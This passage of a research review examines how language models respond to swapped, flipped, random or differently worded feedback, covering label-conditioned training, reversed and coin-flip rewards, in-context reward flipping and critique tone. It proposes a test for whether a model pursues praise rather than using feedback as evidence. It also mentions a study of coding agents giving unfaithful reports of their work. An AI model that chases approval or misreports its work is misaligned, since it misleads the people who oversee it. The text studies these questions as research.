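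where x is the task, y the output, c the tag and θ the model's weights. Suppose the data contain a correct version of `total` tagged "good" and the faulty version tagged "bad". Training makes both programs more likely, each after its own tag, and nothing in the formula penalises the faulty loop. The tag expresses only approval or disapproval, but it works as a description of the program that follows. The model has no reason to pursue the "good" tag either, because the software supplies it before the model starts writing.

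*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used this method from the start of training, on models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the software put a special marker, good or bad, in front of it. Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for a model trained with the markers and given the good one when generating text. Adding the markers only later in training reduced toxicity much less.

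They also tried discarding the bad text. This worked better for one of their three tasks, avoiding style errors in Python code, but the markers gave the best compromise between clean output and general ability across all three. A model trained on labelled bad text can still learn about language from it.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a worse and a better answer into the same training text, with labels such as "Bad" and "Good", so the model could read one answer while learning to write the other. They trained it to predict the answers but not the labels, and randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier text to discourage copying. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary label-conditioned training in 42.3% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary ones in 29.6%. The contrast between the answers may have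 helped, but each training text also gave the model more to read.

### Why a consistent swap changes only the names

Suppose the tags are two symbols, A and B, that never occur in ordinary text. A language model represents each symbol as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. One experimenter puts A before good text and B before bad text, and another does the reverse.

Take any weights θ that the first experimenter might reach, and exchange the embeddings of A and B to get new weights θ′. Then

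p_θ′(y | x, B) = p_θ(y | x, A) and p_θ′(y | x, A) = p_θ(y | x, B).

The loss of θ′ on the second experimenter's data is therefore exactly the loss of θ on the first experimenter's data. If the two embeddings also have the same starting values, neither arrangement is easier to learn. (Korbak and colleagues' models had to predict the markers too, so for them the exchange would have to include the weights that produce the markers.)

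This argument still holds when the symbols are called "good" and "bad". After a consistent swap, a model asked for "good" text produces bad text, and vice versa. The model has lost no ability, and a user who knows about the swap can get the same output as before. The contrary evaluator, whose praise indicated a wrong answer, was equally useful to a learner that knew her habits.

Swapping only some of the tags does destroy information. Suppose half the training text is good and the software flips a random share e of the tags. Of the text tagged "good", the share that really is good is

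0.5(1 − e) / (0.5(1 − e) + 0.5e) = 1 − e.

A model that fits the data perfectly will produce good text at this rate when somebody asks for "good".

| Share of tags flipped | Good text after "good" | Good text after "bad" | Information in the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

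Flipping half the tags is the worst case, because the tag then has no connection with quality. Flipping 90% of them does no more damage than flipping 10%, provided that the user asks for "bad". The figures also depend on how common good text is. If only a fifth of the text is good, flipping 10% of the tags means that a request for "good" produces good text only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of the time, because there is more bad text to mislabel.

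### When the labels are ordinary words

The symmetry no longer holds if the labels are words a trained model already knows. Its training texts use "excellent" and "horrible" to describe different things, so it may write better after "excellent" even before labelled training begins. Exchanging the two words' embeddings would also change how the model handles every other sentence containing them. Training with swapped words therefore starts at a disadvantage. Even if it succeeds, the old meanings might return on tasks unlike the training examples.

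Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, found that familiar words work better than new symbols. They started from Quark, a 2022 method that sorts outputs into five levels of reward and gives each level a new symbol. They replaced the symbols with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from GPT2-large and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. The average was 0.148 with Quark's symbols and 0.082 with the phrases. The first figure came from an existing Quark model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

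For a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained both versions themselves, one with words from "Excellent" to "Horrible" and the other with symbols. GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with those of a model trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It preferred the summaries from the version trained with words 50% of the time, and those from the version trained with symbols 36% of the time. The words may have helped because of what they mean, or because the model had processed them many times before and had never processed the symbols. Using "Excellent" for the worst summaries and "Horrible" for the best would separate these explanations, because the words would be just as familiar but their meanings would be misleading.

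Free-form comments did not work as well as fixed phrases. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own feedback on the summaries, the trained model was about as good as before training. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, which would have weakened the link between the comments and the text, much as flipping tags does. In a dialogue task where GPT-3.5 Turbo chose from four fixed phrases, the number of responses it rated "harmless and very helpful" rose by 49% during training.

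*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) returned to free comments. Its method trains a model to produce a response given the comment that the response received, first on a fixed collection and then on new responses that the model generates during training. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned this perfectly would satisfy

p(y | x, f) ∝ p(y | x) · p(f | x, y),

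where f is the comment and the last factor is a model of the evaluator. The trained model therefore absorbs the evaluator's habits along with the facts. If a reviewer calls every long answer "thorough and correct", a request for a "thorough and correct" answer will tend to produce a long one.

According to the paper, the method's promise depends on the meanings of the words in the feedback. Image generators can combine parts of different captions into a picture that matches no caption they trained on. Similarly, a model that has seen responses described as "correct but rambling" and "concise but wrong" might be able to write one that is correct and concise. It could not do this if each whole comment were replaced with an arbitrary symbol.

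Swapping verdicts cleanly is also harder in free comments. If an experimenter turns "Bad work, the loop skips the last item" into "Good work, the loop skips the last item", the statement about the loop still describes a fault. A model could learn to ignore the verdict and rely on the rest of the sentence.

### "Correct", "incorrect" and random strings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, tested the effect of swapped and meaningless labels in training agents. They collected GPT-3.5's attempts at school mathematics problems, which it worked through step by step with a calculator, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained Llama 2 models to imitate both successes and failures. Each problem came with a request to answer it "correctly" if a successful attempt followed, or "incorrectly" if a failed one did. After training, the models always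 received the request that had accompanied successes.

Changing these labels barely affected average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Kind of label | Label on successes | Label on failures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning | Correct | Incorrect | 63.55% |
| Usual meaning | Good | Bad | 63.91% |
| Exchanged | Incorrect | Correct | 63.33% |
| Meaningless | A random string | Another random string | 64.04% |
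| Meaningless | A | B | 63.15% |

When asked for an "incorrect" solution, the model trained with swapped labels solved about as many problems as the model in the first row did when asked for a "correct" one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels help by distinguishing successes from failures, whatever the words mean. The relabelling argument predicts this result for arbitrary symbols, and the result suggests that training can override a label's ordinary meaning.

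However, a model that ignored its labels would also produce five similar scores. The main experiments measured the labels' effect by including training on the same mixture of attempts without them.

| Model and number of successes | Successes only | With failures, unlabelled | With failures, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 | 55.90% | 63.39% | 64.64% |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | 64.17% | 64.95% | 67.42% |
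| 13 billion parameters, 2,000 | 65.18% | 66.53% | 67.74% |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | 70.76% | 69.10% | 71.28% |

Labels added only 1.2 to 2.5 points. For the smaller model with 2,000 successes, unlabelled failures accounted for 7.5 of the 8.7 points gained, probably because a failed attempt can still contain a lot of sound reasoning. Even a useless label would have lowered the score by only a point or two, so the comparison of five labels could not have revealed much.

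Asking each model for a failure would have been a stronger test. A model that had learned the swapped labels should make many more mistakes when asked for a "correct" solution than when asked for a failure, while a model that ignored the labels should do equally well on both requests.

Some of the results do suggest that the models used the labels. The smaller model called its calculator incorrectly in 3.58% of cases after training on successes alone, 10.47% after training on successes and unlabelled failures, and 7.90% when the failures were labelled. The labels seem to have kept it from copying some of the errors. On questions about Wikipedia articles, giving better and worse failures separate labels raised the smaller model's rate of exactly right answers from 28.80% to 29.76%.

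Training on failures could hurt a model even when they were labelled accurately. When the failures came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, labelled training lowered average accuracy from 55.90% to 52.74%. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that models learned much more from plausible near misses than from other wrong answers.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, later compared the method with several others on the 7-billion-parameter model. Average mathematics accuracy was 50.98% after training on successes only, 54.85% with unlabelled failures added and 55.87% with labelled ones. Chain of Hindsight reached 50.12%, but it needs a success and a failure on the same problem, which were often unavailable. Here too, adding failures without labels produced most of the improvement.

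### Reversing the sign of a reward

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning uses the same weight update as COACH, with a reward r in place of the trainer's feedback, so replacing r with −r reverses the update. If the correct version of `total` receives −1 and the faulty one +1, training makes the faulty loop more likely in response to the same request. Asking for "bad" will not correct this, because reinforcement learning has no tag for the user to choose.

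Many current methods compare a group of outputs for the same task. GRPO, one of the most common, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. If the experimenter rewards wrong answers instead, every sign flips. The two training runs are exact opposites only at first, because the models soon generate different outputs to learn from.

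However, a negative reward does not always suppress the content it applies to. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023), certain passwords appeared only in training examples that gave a 160-million-parameter model an incentive not to write them. In one specially designed set-up, the model still guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance, so it had learned something about them from training meant only to discourage them.

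### Rewards decided by a coin

Researchers can use random rewards to test whether a model needs the information in a reward. If a coin flip decides the reward for each answer, the reward is independent of correctness. In label-conditioned training, this corresponds to flipping half the tags. In GRPO, the positive and negative updates should cancel on average, apart from the effects of clipping, which limits how far one round of training can shift the probability of each word.

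In 2025, however, Shao and others reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards produced large gains. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or became worse, and the gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

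Shao and others suggested that the gains came from clipping, which can favour behaviour the model is already likely to produce. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which may suit these problems. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them partly to the model's initial strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

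Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or incorrect rewards push such a model towards retrieving memorised answers. When Wu and others generated new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to sustained improvement, which supports this explanation.

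Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of its training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on short arithmetic word problems, with rewards that were either correct or decided by coin flips. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

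| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | Not given here | +26.8 |

Mid-training is a later training stage that uses more carefully chosen, task-focused text. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. It was the best result among twelve mid-training checkpoints, the worst of which lost 11.8 points on average. Random rewards were therefore unreliable even for mid-trained models.

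Mao and colleagues tested whether better initial answers explained the difference between checkpoints by training two of them on the same stored answers, with rewards set by the same coin flips. On answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. On answers written by the end-of-pretraining checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6, respectively. Since both checkpoints trained on the same answers and rewards, something about the checkpoints themselves must have mattered.

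Another control replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction indicated what kind of task to attempt but gave no information about any particular answer.

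Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt draws out a useful behaviour, which some sequences of coin-flip rewards then strengthen by chance. They acknowledge that the model may only be getting more reliable at producing answers it could already find. If they are right, an improvement after rewarded training does not show that the model learned from the judgements unless it exceeds the improvement from random rewards on the same tasks.

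Reporting only the best run can also bring back information about correctness that the rewards lack. Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries no information about correctness, but the guarantee holds for a whole training procedure only if nobody uses the correct answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep. An experimenter who trains 32 models with coin-flip rewards and keeps the most accurate one has used the correct answers to choose it.

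## What happens when rewards shown in a prompt are flipped?

Researchers can also falsify rewards without training a model on them. They show the model its earlier answers with the wrong rewards attached, ask it to answer again, and check whether it does worse than with the true rewards.

### Learning from scored attempts

In-context reinforcement learning keeps a model's weights fixed and adds each of its attempts, with the reward, to the prompt for the next attempt. If the answers improve as attempts accumulate, the rewards may be the cause, or the model may be copying or building on its earlier answers.

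Changing the rewards while keeping the answers the same separates these explanations. Deleting the rewards shows whether they help the model more than the answers alone. Random rewards look like feedback but carry no information. Flipped rewards carry all the original information in reverse, so a model that takes them at face value should do worse than a model with no rewards.

The comparison is exact for only one step. A flipped reward can change the model's next answer, which then enters the record, so after several rounds the two conditions no longer contain the same answers. An experimenter can avoid this by giving every condition the same stored attempts.

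### Sorting bank customers' questions

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models on bandit problems, in which a learner sees the reward for its own choice but not the rewards other choices would have earned. In one task, Banking77, the model sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories such as "declined transfer". Another, CLINC150, had 150 categories. After each answer, the model received feedback on whether it was right, but was never given the correct category.

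The table shows the percentage of separate test questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Each earlier attempt had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the prompt, which made the model's answers more varied.

| Attempts and verdicts in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of the run) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Right answers only, with verdicts | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| All answers, true verdicts | 45.8 | 58.2 |
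| All answers, 10% of verdicts inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| All answers, no verdicts | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All answers, every verdict inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Wrong answers only, with verdicts | 21.4 | 20.8 |

When the record included all answers, accuracy was 15 to 19 points higher with true verdicts than with no verdicts, so the verdicts affected the model's answers.

In the version of the experiment shown here, Llama improved considerably even when every verdict was false. Most of its early answers were wrong, so most of the inverted verdicts were praise for mistakes, and a model that relied on them should have got worse. Monea and colleagues call the gains without verdicts or with inverted ones negligible. That doesn't fit this result, but it is true of another version, which kept every attempt in the prompt and where accuracy fell or barely changed.

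One likely reason it didn't is that the category names have ordinary meanings. If a customer writes "It declined my transfer" and the model answers "declined transfer", the customer's message is good evidence against a verdict of "wrong". The experiment doesn't show whether Llama treated the inverted verdicts as false or just gave them little weight.

The software also added "Good job!" to verdicts on right answers and "You can do better!" to verdicts on wrong ones, so inverting the feedback changed both the information and the praise or blame that came with it.

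### Why right answers alone worked best

Keeping only the right answers produced the highest accuracy on both tasks. As with Thorndike's verdicts, "right" carried much more information than "wrong", about 6.3 bits compared with 0.02 if all 77 categories were equally likely.

However, adding the wrong answers lowered accuracy on Banking77 from 66.0% to 45.8%. A lack of information can't explain this drop, because an ideal learner would do no worse after seeing the wrong answers. Llama may have copied some of them despite the verdicts, as Gumaan's small models copied actions marked as failures.

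Once the software has removed every wrong answer, only correct examples remain in the record, and the model could learn from them even if it ignored "Good job!" None of the conditions kept the right answers and deleted the praise, so the result doesn't show that the praise itself helped.

The same problem affects a further experiment, in which the researchers replaced the category names with arbitrary ones such as "label5" so that the model could no longer guess a category from its name. When the prompt kept only right answers, Llama's accuracy on the relabelled Banking77 rose from 2.0% to 45.4%. When the prompt contained right and wrong answers with their verdicts, Llama finished at 1.8%. Without any reward signal, the models didn't improve. The reward was therefore essential, but it may have helped only by determining which examples the software put in the prompt.

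### Scores for repeated attempts at one task

Monea and colleagues used a new question each time, whereas Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had GPT-4.1 attempt the same problem repeatedly. They showed it its earlier attempts with numerical scores, and alternated between asking for an answer different from all of them and asking for the best answer it could give. Within 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of a set of Game of 24 problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts.

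No condition flipped the rewards. Performance dropped when the rewards were absent, but the controls changed more than the information. One control set every reward to zero. In the Game of 24, zero meant that the remaining numbers could not make 24, so the model received a false verdict of failure instead of no verdict. Another control removed the rewards but also changed the instructions, asking for a different answer every time.

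Song and colleagues also measured the attention heads of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, as it processed stories with a reward of 1 or 10. Attention heads determine how much the model draws on each part of the text. In 29.1% of the heads examined, attention to a story was significantly correlated with its reward. Some heads attended more to the high-reward stories and others to the low-reward ones. This is good evidence that the model registers rewards, but an agent would have to register them whether it used them as information or as reward.

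Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing flipped condition and reached a very different conclusion. They had Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempt programming problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and simulated science tasks from ScienceWorld. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. On all three benchmarks, the model did clearly better with a record of its earlier attempts than when it started fresh, and it made little difference whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or omitted. On the programming problems, results were slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

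The averages don't rule out a moderate effect, though. On HumanEval+, the share of tests passed was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.6 to +13.0.

The researchers then gave six models the same five stored attempts at each problem and changed only the rewards. With the true rewards, 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem improved on fresh attempts. The true rewards beat both the random and the flipped ones in only 14 of these 147.

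This count of 14 out of 147 cases probably understates the effect of rewards. If rewards had no effect and no two conditions tied, the true rewards would still rank first among the three conditions about a third of the time, or in roughly 49 cases. The lower count suggests many ties, perhaps because a model passed every test in more than one condition, and the researchers classified ties as showing no sensitivity to reward.

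### Copying an attempt despite its score

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the same program again after seeing ten earlier attempts.

| Prompt | Repeats the lowest-scoring attempt | Repeats the highest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with that attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

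Rewards changed the model's choices in the expected direction. When it saw the true score, it repeated the worst attempt less often and the best attempt more often. But even with its low score shown, the worst attempt was over three times as likely to recur as when the model had never seen it. Labelling all ten attempts as complete failures lowered the chance of repeating any of them only from 30.5% to about 27%. The chance was 16.3% when the prompt contained just the problem.

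Kwon and colleagues estimate from the model's probabilities for the worst attempt that rewards have at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Rewards appear to have a relatively larger effect for the best attempt. In the table, showing it raised the repetition rate by 0.7 points, and adding the rewards raised it by another 1.2 points. The attempt's position had a larger effect than either, as moving it to the end of the record increased the rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

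The researchers conclude that the model is mostly imitating examples rather than learning from rewards. Their evidence is that programs with shuffled lines or inserted errors were about as useful in the record as intact ones, so the model was probably not studying its old attempts closely.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers expressed the reward. Monea and colleagues used sentences, while Kwon and colleagues mainly used numbers. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the rewards did noticeably more harm. Applying a word may be easier for the model than comparing ten scores.

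The tasks also differ in how much a reward can add to what the model already knows. A model can often judge a short program by reading it, so it needs the score less and has more reason to doubt a false one. It can't work out what "label5" means by reading the label. An agent that uses feedback as evidence should therefore be more sensitive to rewards in the label task.

Laboratory results are one kind of feedback that a model can't easily work out for itself. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested models that choose which genes to examine next in CRISPR screens, which alter genes to find those with a particular effect. Every language model did worse without labels showing which of its earlier choices had succeeded. Earlier findings were mixed. In one study, several models were largely insensitive to such feedback, but Wainrib and others found that sufficiently capable models benefited substantially.

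### Improving instructions with corrupted scores

Prompt optimisation applies the same idea to instructions. A language model reads earlier instructions for a task and a measure of how well each worked, then writes a better one. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced a method called OPRO, which scores each instruction by the accuracy another model achieved with it.

In one test, PaLM 2-L wrote better instructions when it was shown the accuracy scores than when they were hidden. But the version without scores still listed the instructions from worst to best, so it hid only the size of the differences and not the ranking. The test therefore probably understates how much the evaluations contributed. If PaLM 2-L copied the end of a list as readily as Qwen-3.5-9B did, the order could also have helped without the model understanding it as a ranking. PaLM 2-L is an old model, and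 this result may not hold for current ones.

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, improved the instructions of a system that helps people find hotels, restaurants and trains. One model commented on each turn of the system's conversations and suggested improvements, and another used the comments to rewrite the instructions. When the researchers flipped 20% or 40% of an external signal that evaluated the system, performance stayed close to normal, but it declined when they flipped 60%.

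If an instruction truly succeeds in a share p of conversations and a share e of the evaluations are flipped, its measured success rate is, on average,

e + (1 − 2e)·p.

Suppose two instructions have true success rates of 50% and 60%. If 40% of the evaluations are flipped, their measured rates are 50% and 52%, so the better instruction still ranks first. If 60% are flipped, the measured rates are 50% and 48%, and the worse instruction ranks first. The decline at 60% therefore suggests that the system was favoring instructions with higher measured rates.

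The system's resilience when 40% of evaluations were flipped is weaker evidence that it could extract information from noisy scores. If half the conversations succeed, an evaluation with a 40% chance of being flipped conveys only about 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit for an accurate one. Lin and colleagues point out that the comments on individual turns didn't depend on the corrupted signal, so the system could have kept improving mostly from those comments.

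### Telling the model that the feedback is inverted

If a model stops improving when the rewards in its prompt are random, it must have been using the true rewards, but this doesn't show that it was optimizing for reward. Flipping the rewards without telling the model doesn't show this either, because a model that only uses rewards as information about which answers were good would be misled just as much as one that optimizes for praise.

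The two should behave differently once the experimenter tells the model that every verdict is reversed. Suppose the model sorts questions into categories with arbitrary names, so it can't rely on what the names mean, and then gets a question similar to an earlier one.

| Earlier answer | Feedback the model saw | Evidence user | Reward user | Model that only copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Wrong! You can do better!" | Repeats it | Avoids it | Repeats it |
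| Wrong | "Correct! Good job!" | Avoids it | Repeats it | Repeats it |

None of the experiments in this section included this condition. Monea and colleagues told their models that the feedback would indicate whether their answers were correct, even when the researchers had inverted it. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues instructed the model to imitate the attempts with higher rewards.

The test needs words of praise and blame, because inverting a numerical scale can also invert what counts as approval. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) includes an OPRO-style prompt which states that "higher scores indicate better quality". If an experimenter changed "higher" to "lower", a model trying to get a good evaluation and a model trying to write good instructions would both aim for low scores. Verbal praise avoids this problem because "Good job!" is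 still praise when the model knows that it follows only wrong answers.

The model also has to expect more inverted feedback, because otherwise it has no praise to gain by answering wrongly. It may also care about what the experimenter really thinks of its work, and would then give right answers and accept the blame. The test can therefore reveal a model that pursues the praise shown in the prompt, but would miss one that pursues approval it believes the experimenter is withholding.

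A model that keeps repeating praised mistakes might have failed to apply the explanation that praise and blame are swapped. To check, the experimenter could repeat the test with the symbols A and B in place of praise and blame, first telling the model that A means right and then that the two are swapped. If the model adjusts to swapped symbols but not to swapped praise, it has understood the task and the words of praise are still influencing it. That influence could come from a desire for praise, or just from a habit of reading "Good job!" as a sign that the answer was right.

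## What happens when a critique's correctness is crossed with its tone?

Experimenters can separately vary whether a critique correctly identifies the fault and whether its wording praises or blames the agent. Praise and blame keep their ordinary meanings in this design. Telling a model that the two have swapped meanings, by contrast, works only if the model treats the explanation as true and keeps applying it.

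### Four messages about one loop

The function `total` still stops one item early and returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3. Suppose the agent receives one of these messages.

| | Praising | Blaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct critique** | "Great effort, but it fails. The loop should run to the last item." | "Careless work, and it fails. The loop should run to the last item." |
| **Incorrect critique** | "Great effort, but it fails. The total should start from 1." | "Careless work, and it fails. The total should start from 1." |

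"It fails" is true in all four messages, so only the diagnosis can mislead the agent. If the agent follows the incorrect diagnosis, its program returns 4 for the same list and still fails.

Let CP and CB be the success rates of the next attempt after a correct critique that praises or blames, and IP and IB the same rates after an incorrect critique. The experimenter can then calculate three quantities:

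Correctness effect = ½ · [(CP − IP) + (CB − IB)]

Tone effect = ½ · [(CB − CP) + (IB − IP)]

Interaction = (CB − IB) − (CP − IP)

The correctness effect is the average gain from a correct diagnosis over an incorrect one, and the tone effect is the average gain from blame over praise. The interaction is positive if a correct diagnosis adds more when the reviewer blames the agent than when the reviewer praises it.

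The success rates below are invented. They assume that an agent told only "It fails" would repair the program 60% of the time.

| Invented agent | CP | CB | IP | IB | Correctness effect | Tone effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each critique against the code | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts every critique | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | +60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the diagnosis and rewrites more after blame | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 0 | +10 | 0 |
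| Follows critiques more closely after blame | 80% | 90% | 50% | 30% | +45 | −5 | +30 |

The first two agents both use the critique as evidence, but the gullible one has the larger correctness effect. Comparing them with the 60% baseline distinguishes them, because wrong advice harms only the gullible one. The third agent responds only to tone.

The fourth agent has a small tone effect because blame helps it by 10 points when the critique is correct and harms it by 20 when the critique is incorrect. A researcher who used only correct critiques would conclude that blame improves this agent's work.

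An agent that seeks approval could also produce the second pattern, and an agent that uses feedback as evidence could produce the fourth if it took harsh wording as a sign that the reviewer was sure of the fault. The design therefore separates responses to content from responses to tone, but it only partly separates evidence from reward.

Records of real conversations are a poor substitute for an experiment that varies correctness and tone separately, because the same message can contain both blame and information. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 849 messages from sessions in which users had challenged an agent's account of its work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, versus 18% in a comparison sample of the same size. Some of the dissatisfied users also supplied facts, such as the result of a fresh build. Under 1% of the messages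 in either sample were abusive, so very harsh feedback may matter less in practice than ordinary annoyance.

### Polite and rude requests

Most research on tone varies how a user phrases a request, before the model has done any work. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) used eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, on the hypothesis that the best level would depend on the language and its culture.

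In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% with very polite wording to 84.8% with very rude wording. They note that earlier studies had linked rudeness to worse results, and suggest that newer models may respond differently. But the four-point gap equals two questions out of 50, so a different set of questions could easily close or reverse it.

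The measure of success also matters, because more sophisticated language isn't necessarily more accurate. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment by Zarra and Chiheb in which polite prompts produced a 14.1% increase in the "linguistic sophistication" of answers from DistilGPT2, a 2019 model with 82 million parameters.

A rude request contains no judgment of the model's work, so it gives the model little reason to change its beliefs about that work. These experiments therefore isolate tone better than most feedback experiments, but for the same reason they can't show how an agent responds when somebody blames it for a mistake.

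### One critique in three tones

In the translation study *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu and colleagues tested the tone of feedback itself. They had seven open models, with roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters, translate 1,000 English and 1,000 German sentences from parliamentary records. Each sentence was translated into three other languages, which gave six directions, such as English to German. Each model also scored translations, including its own, from 0 to 100 and commented on them.

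The researchers drew a balanced sample of 29,400 comments. GPT-OSS-20B then reworded each one in a positive, neutral or negative tone, with instructions to keep the score and the main points. The original translator read one version and either revised its first translation or left it unchanged. Other versions of the comments varied the layout and the amount of detail.

The automatic metric xCOMET estimated each revision's quality from the source sentence and the translation. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100.

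| Feedback the translator read | Average quality |
|---|---|
| None (the original translation) | 83.46 |
| The evaluator's own wording | 82.13 |
| Neutral wording | 83.50 |
| Positive wording | 81.78 |
| Negative wording | 81.69 |
| Low detail | 83.30 |
| High detail | 80.67 |

The first two averages cover the full set of translations and comments, and the others cover the sample.

Positive and negative wording differed by only 0.09 points, while both scored about 1.8 points below neutral wording. Using emotional wording at all seems to have mattered much more than whether it was kind or harsh. An experiment with only the four messages about `total` would miss such an effect because it has no neutral condition. The praising and blaming versions would score about the same, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that emotional wording makes no difference.

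The amount of detail had a larger effect, and low-detail comments led to better revisions for every model in every translation direction. In one example, a translator turned a German phrase meaning "than all others combined" into "more than any other single factor". The low-detail comment gave a score of 75, named the two faulty phrases and recommended revising them. The high-detail comment also described what the translation got right and explained each fault at length.

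Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may distract the model by pointing to several things to revise, or that short feedback may resemble the instructions in the model's training data. Some of the detail may also have been wrong, because the evaluators had no reference translation.

That last possibility affects the tone results too. The researchers kept each critique's main content the same across tones but didn't check whether it was correct, so the averages include both good and bad advice. If harsh wording made models follow critiques more closely, it could have improved some revisions and worsened others, leaving almost no average difference, much as happened with the fourth invented agent.

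Feedback also did little to improve translations overall. Even with neutral wording, the revised translations were only about as good as the originals. In a separate test on 2,700 examples, quality rose by 0.39 points when translators tried again without any feedback. The comparison between tones may therefore mostly show which wording least harmed translations that were already good.

### Severity drift and the cost of rewording

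Rewording a comment in a negative tone often changed the critique as well. Two language models checked 84 pairs of original and reworded comments, and a third settled disagreements. By a strict standard, 7 of the 12 negative versions preserved the critique, compared with 63 of the 72 other versions.

The usual failure was severity drift, in which a mixed or favourable assessment became generally unfavourable. One evaluator had given a translation 95 out of 100 with a minor reservation about style, but the negative version condemned the translation much more broadly. The translator would still have seen the score of 95 alongside the harsh comment. A poor revision could then be a response to the tone, the exaggerated fault or the contradiction between the comment and the score.

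Rewording the comments with almost no changes also lowered the revisions' scores, by 1.87 points compared with the evaluators' own wording. Revisions based on the positive and negative versions scored only 0.35 and 0.45 points lower, respectively, than those based on the evaluators' wording, so those deficits can't be attributed to tone. Comparing them with the neutral versions is fairer, because the same model reworded all three. But it is unclear why neutral rewording appeared to raise quality by 1.37 points when near-identical rewording lowered it. The neutral versions may have differed in other ways, such as clarity.

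The tone results were also measured only with xCOMET. For the layout of the feedback, the researchers used a second metric, MetricX-24, on part of the data. Feedback with labelled fields scored 1.56 points higher than the evaluators' wording on xCOMET, but this advantage disappeared on MetricX-24. The advantage of neutral wording might also disappear on a second metric. Low-detail feedback scored higher than high-detail feedback on both metrics, and also when evaluators wrote short or long feedback directly, without rewording.

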